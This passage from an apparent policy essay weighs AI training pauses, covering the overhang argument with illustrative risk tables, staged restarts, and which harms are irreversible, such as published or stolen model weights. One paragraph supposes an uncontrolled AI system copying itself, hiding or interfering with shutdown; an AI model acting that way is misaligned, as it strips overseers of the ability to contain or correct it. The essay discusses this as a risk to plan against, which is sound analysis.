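Critics of AI pauses argue that a pause could even make development more dangerous after it ends. The argument is about an overhang, the gap that builds up between the systems developers are allowed to train and the ones they could train. It has five steps:

1. A law stops companies from training larger models.
2. Chip companies keep making more and better chips, and researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms.
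3. When the law expires, companies can use several years of improvements at once.
4. They therefore train a model far beyond anything they have tested, instead of passing through the models in between.
5. A large jump is more dangerous than several small ones, because people have less chance to notice a problem while it is still manageable.

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months. Without a pause, companies train models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the original computing power over two years. If they pause for those two years, they can then go straight to 16 times. If better algorithms also make the same computing power twice as useful every year, the effective jump is 64-fold.

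Whether one large jump is more dangerous than several small ones depends on how risk grows with the size of the jump. Suppose one doubling carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Four separate doublings then carry a combined risk of 3.9%. If a single jump of four doublings carries a 4% risk, the overhang adds almost no risk. But if risk grows with the square of the number of doublings, the jump carries a 16% risk. The following figures use the square rule, which is an invented assumption, and leave out algorithms.

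| Path to 16 times the original computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause, four separate doublings | 3.9% |
| Two-year pause, then one jump | 16% |
| The same, after safety research has halved all the risks | 8% |
| Chip growth slows during the pause, so the jump is fourfold, then two doublings | 5.9% |
| Two-year pause, then four separate doublings | 3.9% |
| The same, after safety research has halved all the risks | 2.0% |

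With a single jump, halving the risk through safety research is not enough to make the pause worthwhile. Researchers would have to remove about three quarters of the risk to match the result without a pause. With separate doublings, halving the risk makes the pause clearly safer.

### Whether the jump would happen

If a pause lowers the expected profits from AI, chips will accumulate more slowly, because companies will order fewer of them and investors will fund fewer data centres. In the example, if computing power doubles every year during the pause instead of every six months, the jump is only fourfold.

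Much of the growth in the size of training runs has come from higher spending, not cheaper computing power. If chips' performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as PauseAI assumes, a company with a fixed budget could buy only 1.7 times as much computing power after a two-year pause. To buy 16 times as much, it would also have to increase its spending about ninefold.

A pause might create an overhang of computing power if it covers only training. Companies could still sell access to existing models, use the money to buy chips to run them, and switch those chips to training when the pause ends. A pause on training alone is therefore more likely to create an overhang than one that also slows investment in chips. But the broader pause would leave the public with less computing power for existing AI services while it was in force.

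Algorithms are harder to restrict because researchers can develop ideas in small experiments that no inspector would notice. But they often need large training runs to find out which ideas still work on large models, so a pause should also slow algorithmic progress, though nobody knows by how much. Companies would also have lost some practice at running very large training jobs, and their first attempts at a 16-fold jump might fail.

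Governments can avoid the jump by lifting the restriction in stages. They could let each company double its largest training run every three months, with tests after every step. In the example, companies would then need two more years to catch up with the path they would have followed without a pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit could work similarly while adjusting to the test results.

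A staged release with three months between doublings leaves less time for testing than the six months companies would have had without a pause. A slower schedule would give testers more time but would also extend the restriction. On either schedule, the government needs legal authority and inspectors after the pause formally ends. A fixed-term law cannot provide these unless legislators have passed separate rules for the period after it expires.

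Published modelling does not settle whether catching up quickly is dangerous. Gan finds that it slightly lowers the risk, but assumes that haste adds no danger of its own, which is the point in dispute. Evidence would have to come from tests, such as checking how well researchers can predict a much larger model's behaviour from smaller ones. If their predictions are poor after a fourfold increase, a 16-fold jump is a serious concern.

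The overhang argument shows that a government should plan the restart before it imposes a pause, and should watch chip purchases during the pause. It does not show that development without a pause is safe, because it is about what happens when a pause ends. If chips are already improving faster than safety research, companies may take dangerous steps without a pause too.

### What people cannot undo after going ahead

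A temporary restriction can do permanent harm, as the deaths in Japan show. If a pause delays a treatment, the people who die because it came late cannot be brought back, just as people killed by AI cannot. Supporters of a pause often say that a pause is reversible and an AI catastrophe is not, but the claim about the pause is too strong.

A harmful restriction differs from a catastrophe mainly in scale and in who is left to respond. Survivors of a restriction can repeal it, compensate some of the people who suffered and avoid repeating the mistake, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to do these things. A catastrophe that leaves survivors without control over powerful AI could also prevent them from changing course.

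Many harms from continuing AI development are much easier to reverse. A company can withdraw a faulty service that runs on its own computers, and a government can order it to do so, as Italy did with ChatGPT. A worker who loses a job to AI may find another, though perhaps a worse one. Comparing the permanent losses of a pause with the worst possible outcome of development would be misleading without considering how likely each is.

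Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is one of the clearest irreversible steps, since nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and a later safety update protects only people who choose to install it. The damage may matter less as better defences appear, but if the model helps someone make a biological weapon, one early use could cause a catastrophe.

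Theft of a model's weights can have the same result as publishing them. The company can switch off its own copy, but not one that a criminal group or foreign government has stolen. The longer a company keeps a dangerous model on insecure computers, the less it should count on being able to reverse the decision to build the model.

An uncontrolled AI system could be even harder to recall, because it might copy itself, hide or interfere with attempts to shut it down. Current systems differ greatly in whether they could do this for long, and a system that escapes from a test may be easy to stop. It would be reasonable to treat training a model as reversible only if the developer has good evidence that it can contain and delete the model.

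Going ahead can also become irreversible for economic reasons. If hospitals, banks and armies depend on a system, switching it off could cause deaths or financial losses, so a government might keep it running despite evidence of danger. A pause avoids this problem if it happens before people depend on AI, but a later one may itself cause serious harm.

### When lasting losses cancel the advantage

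The two problems with ending a restriction make each other worse. In the running example, a lasting loss of 3 raises the p* of the one-year pause from 5% to 8%. If an overhang instead cancels 60% of the protection, so that the pause removes 4% of the risk rather than 10%, p* is 12.5%. With both, p* is 20%.

Lasting protection lowers p*. Suppose there is no overhang and the safeguards completed during the pause continue to protect people afterwards, so that the pause removes 20% of the risk instead of 10%. Even with a lasting loss of 3, p* is then 4%, lower than for the original pause. A pause that permanently damages some companies but leaves effective safeguards behind can therefore be easier to justify than one that has no lasting effects.

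The balance between lasting losses and protection depends heavily on who and what the restriction covers. A company that halts alone may permanently lose its lead while another company creates the same danger, so it can lose a lot for very little protection. A joint halt avoids most of that problem. A halt that stops AI research on urgent medical treatments causes permanent losses from the start, so justifying it requires a much higher probability of catastrophe than justifying a halt that exempts such research. The exemption helps only if inspectors can tell medical research from general work on more capable systems.

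Delaying the publication of a powerful model's weights is one of the easier restrictions to defend on these grounds. Publication cannot be reversed, and most customers lose little from a delay because the developer can keep selling access through its own computers. Independent researchers who need the weights lose some time, and some people go without the privacy and low price of running the model themselves. The delay also has to cover other developers, because it protects hardly anyone if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model.
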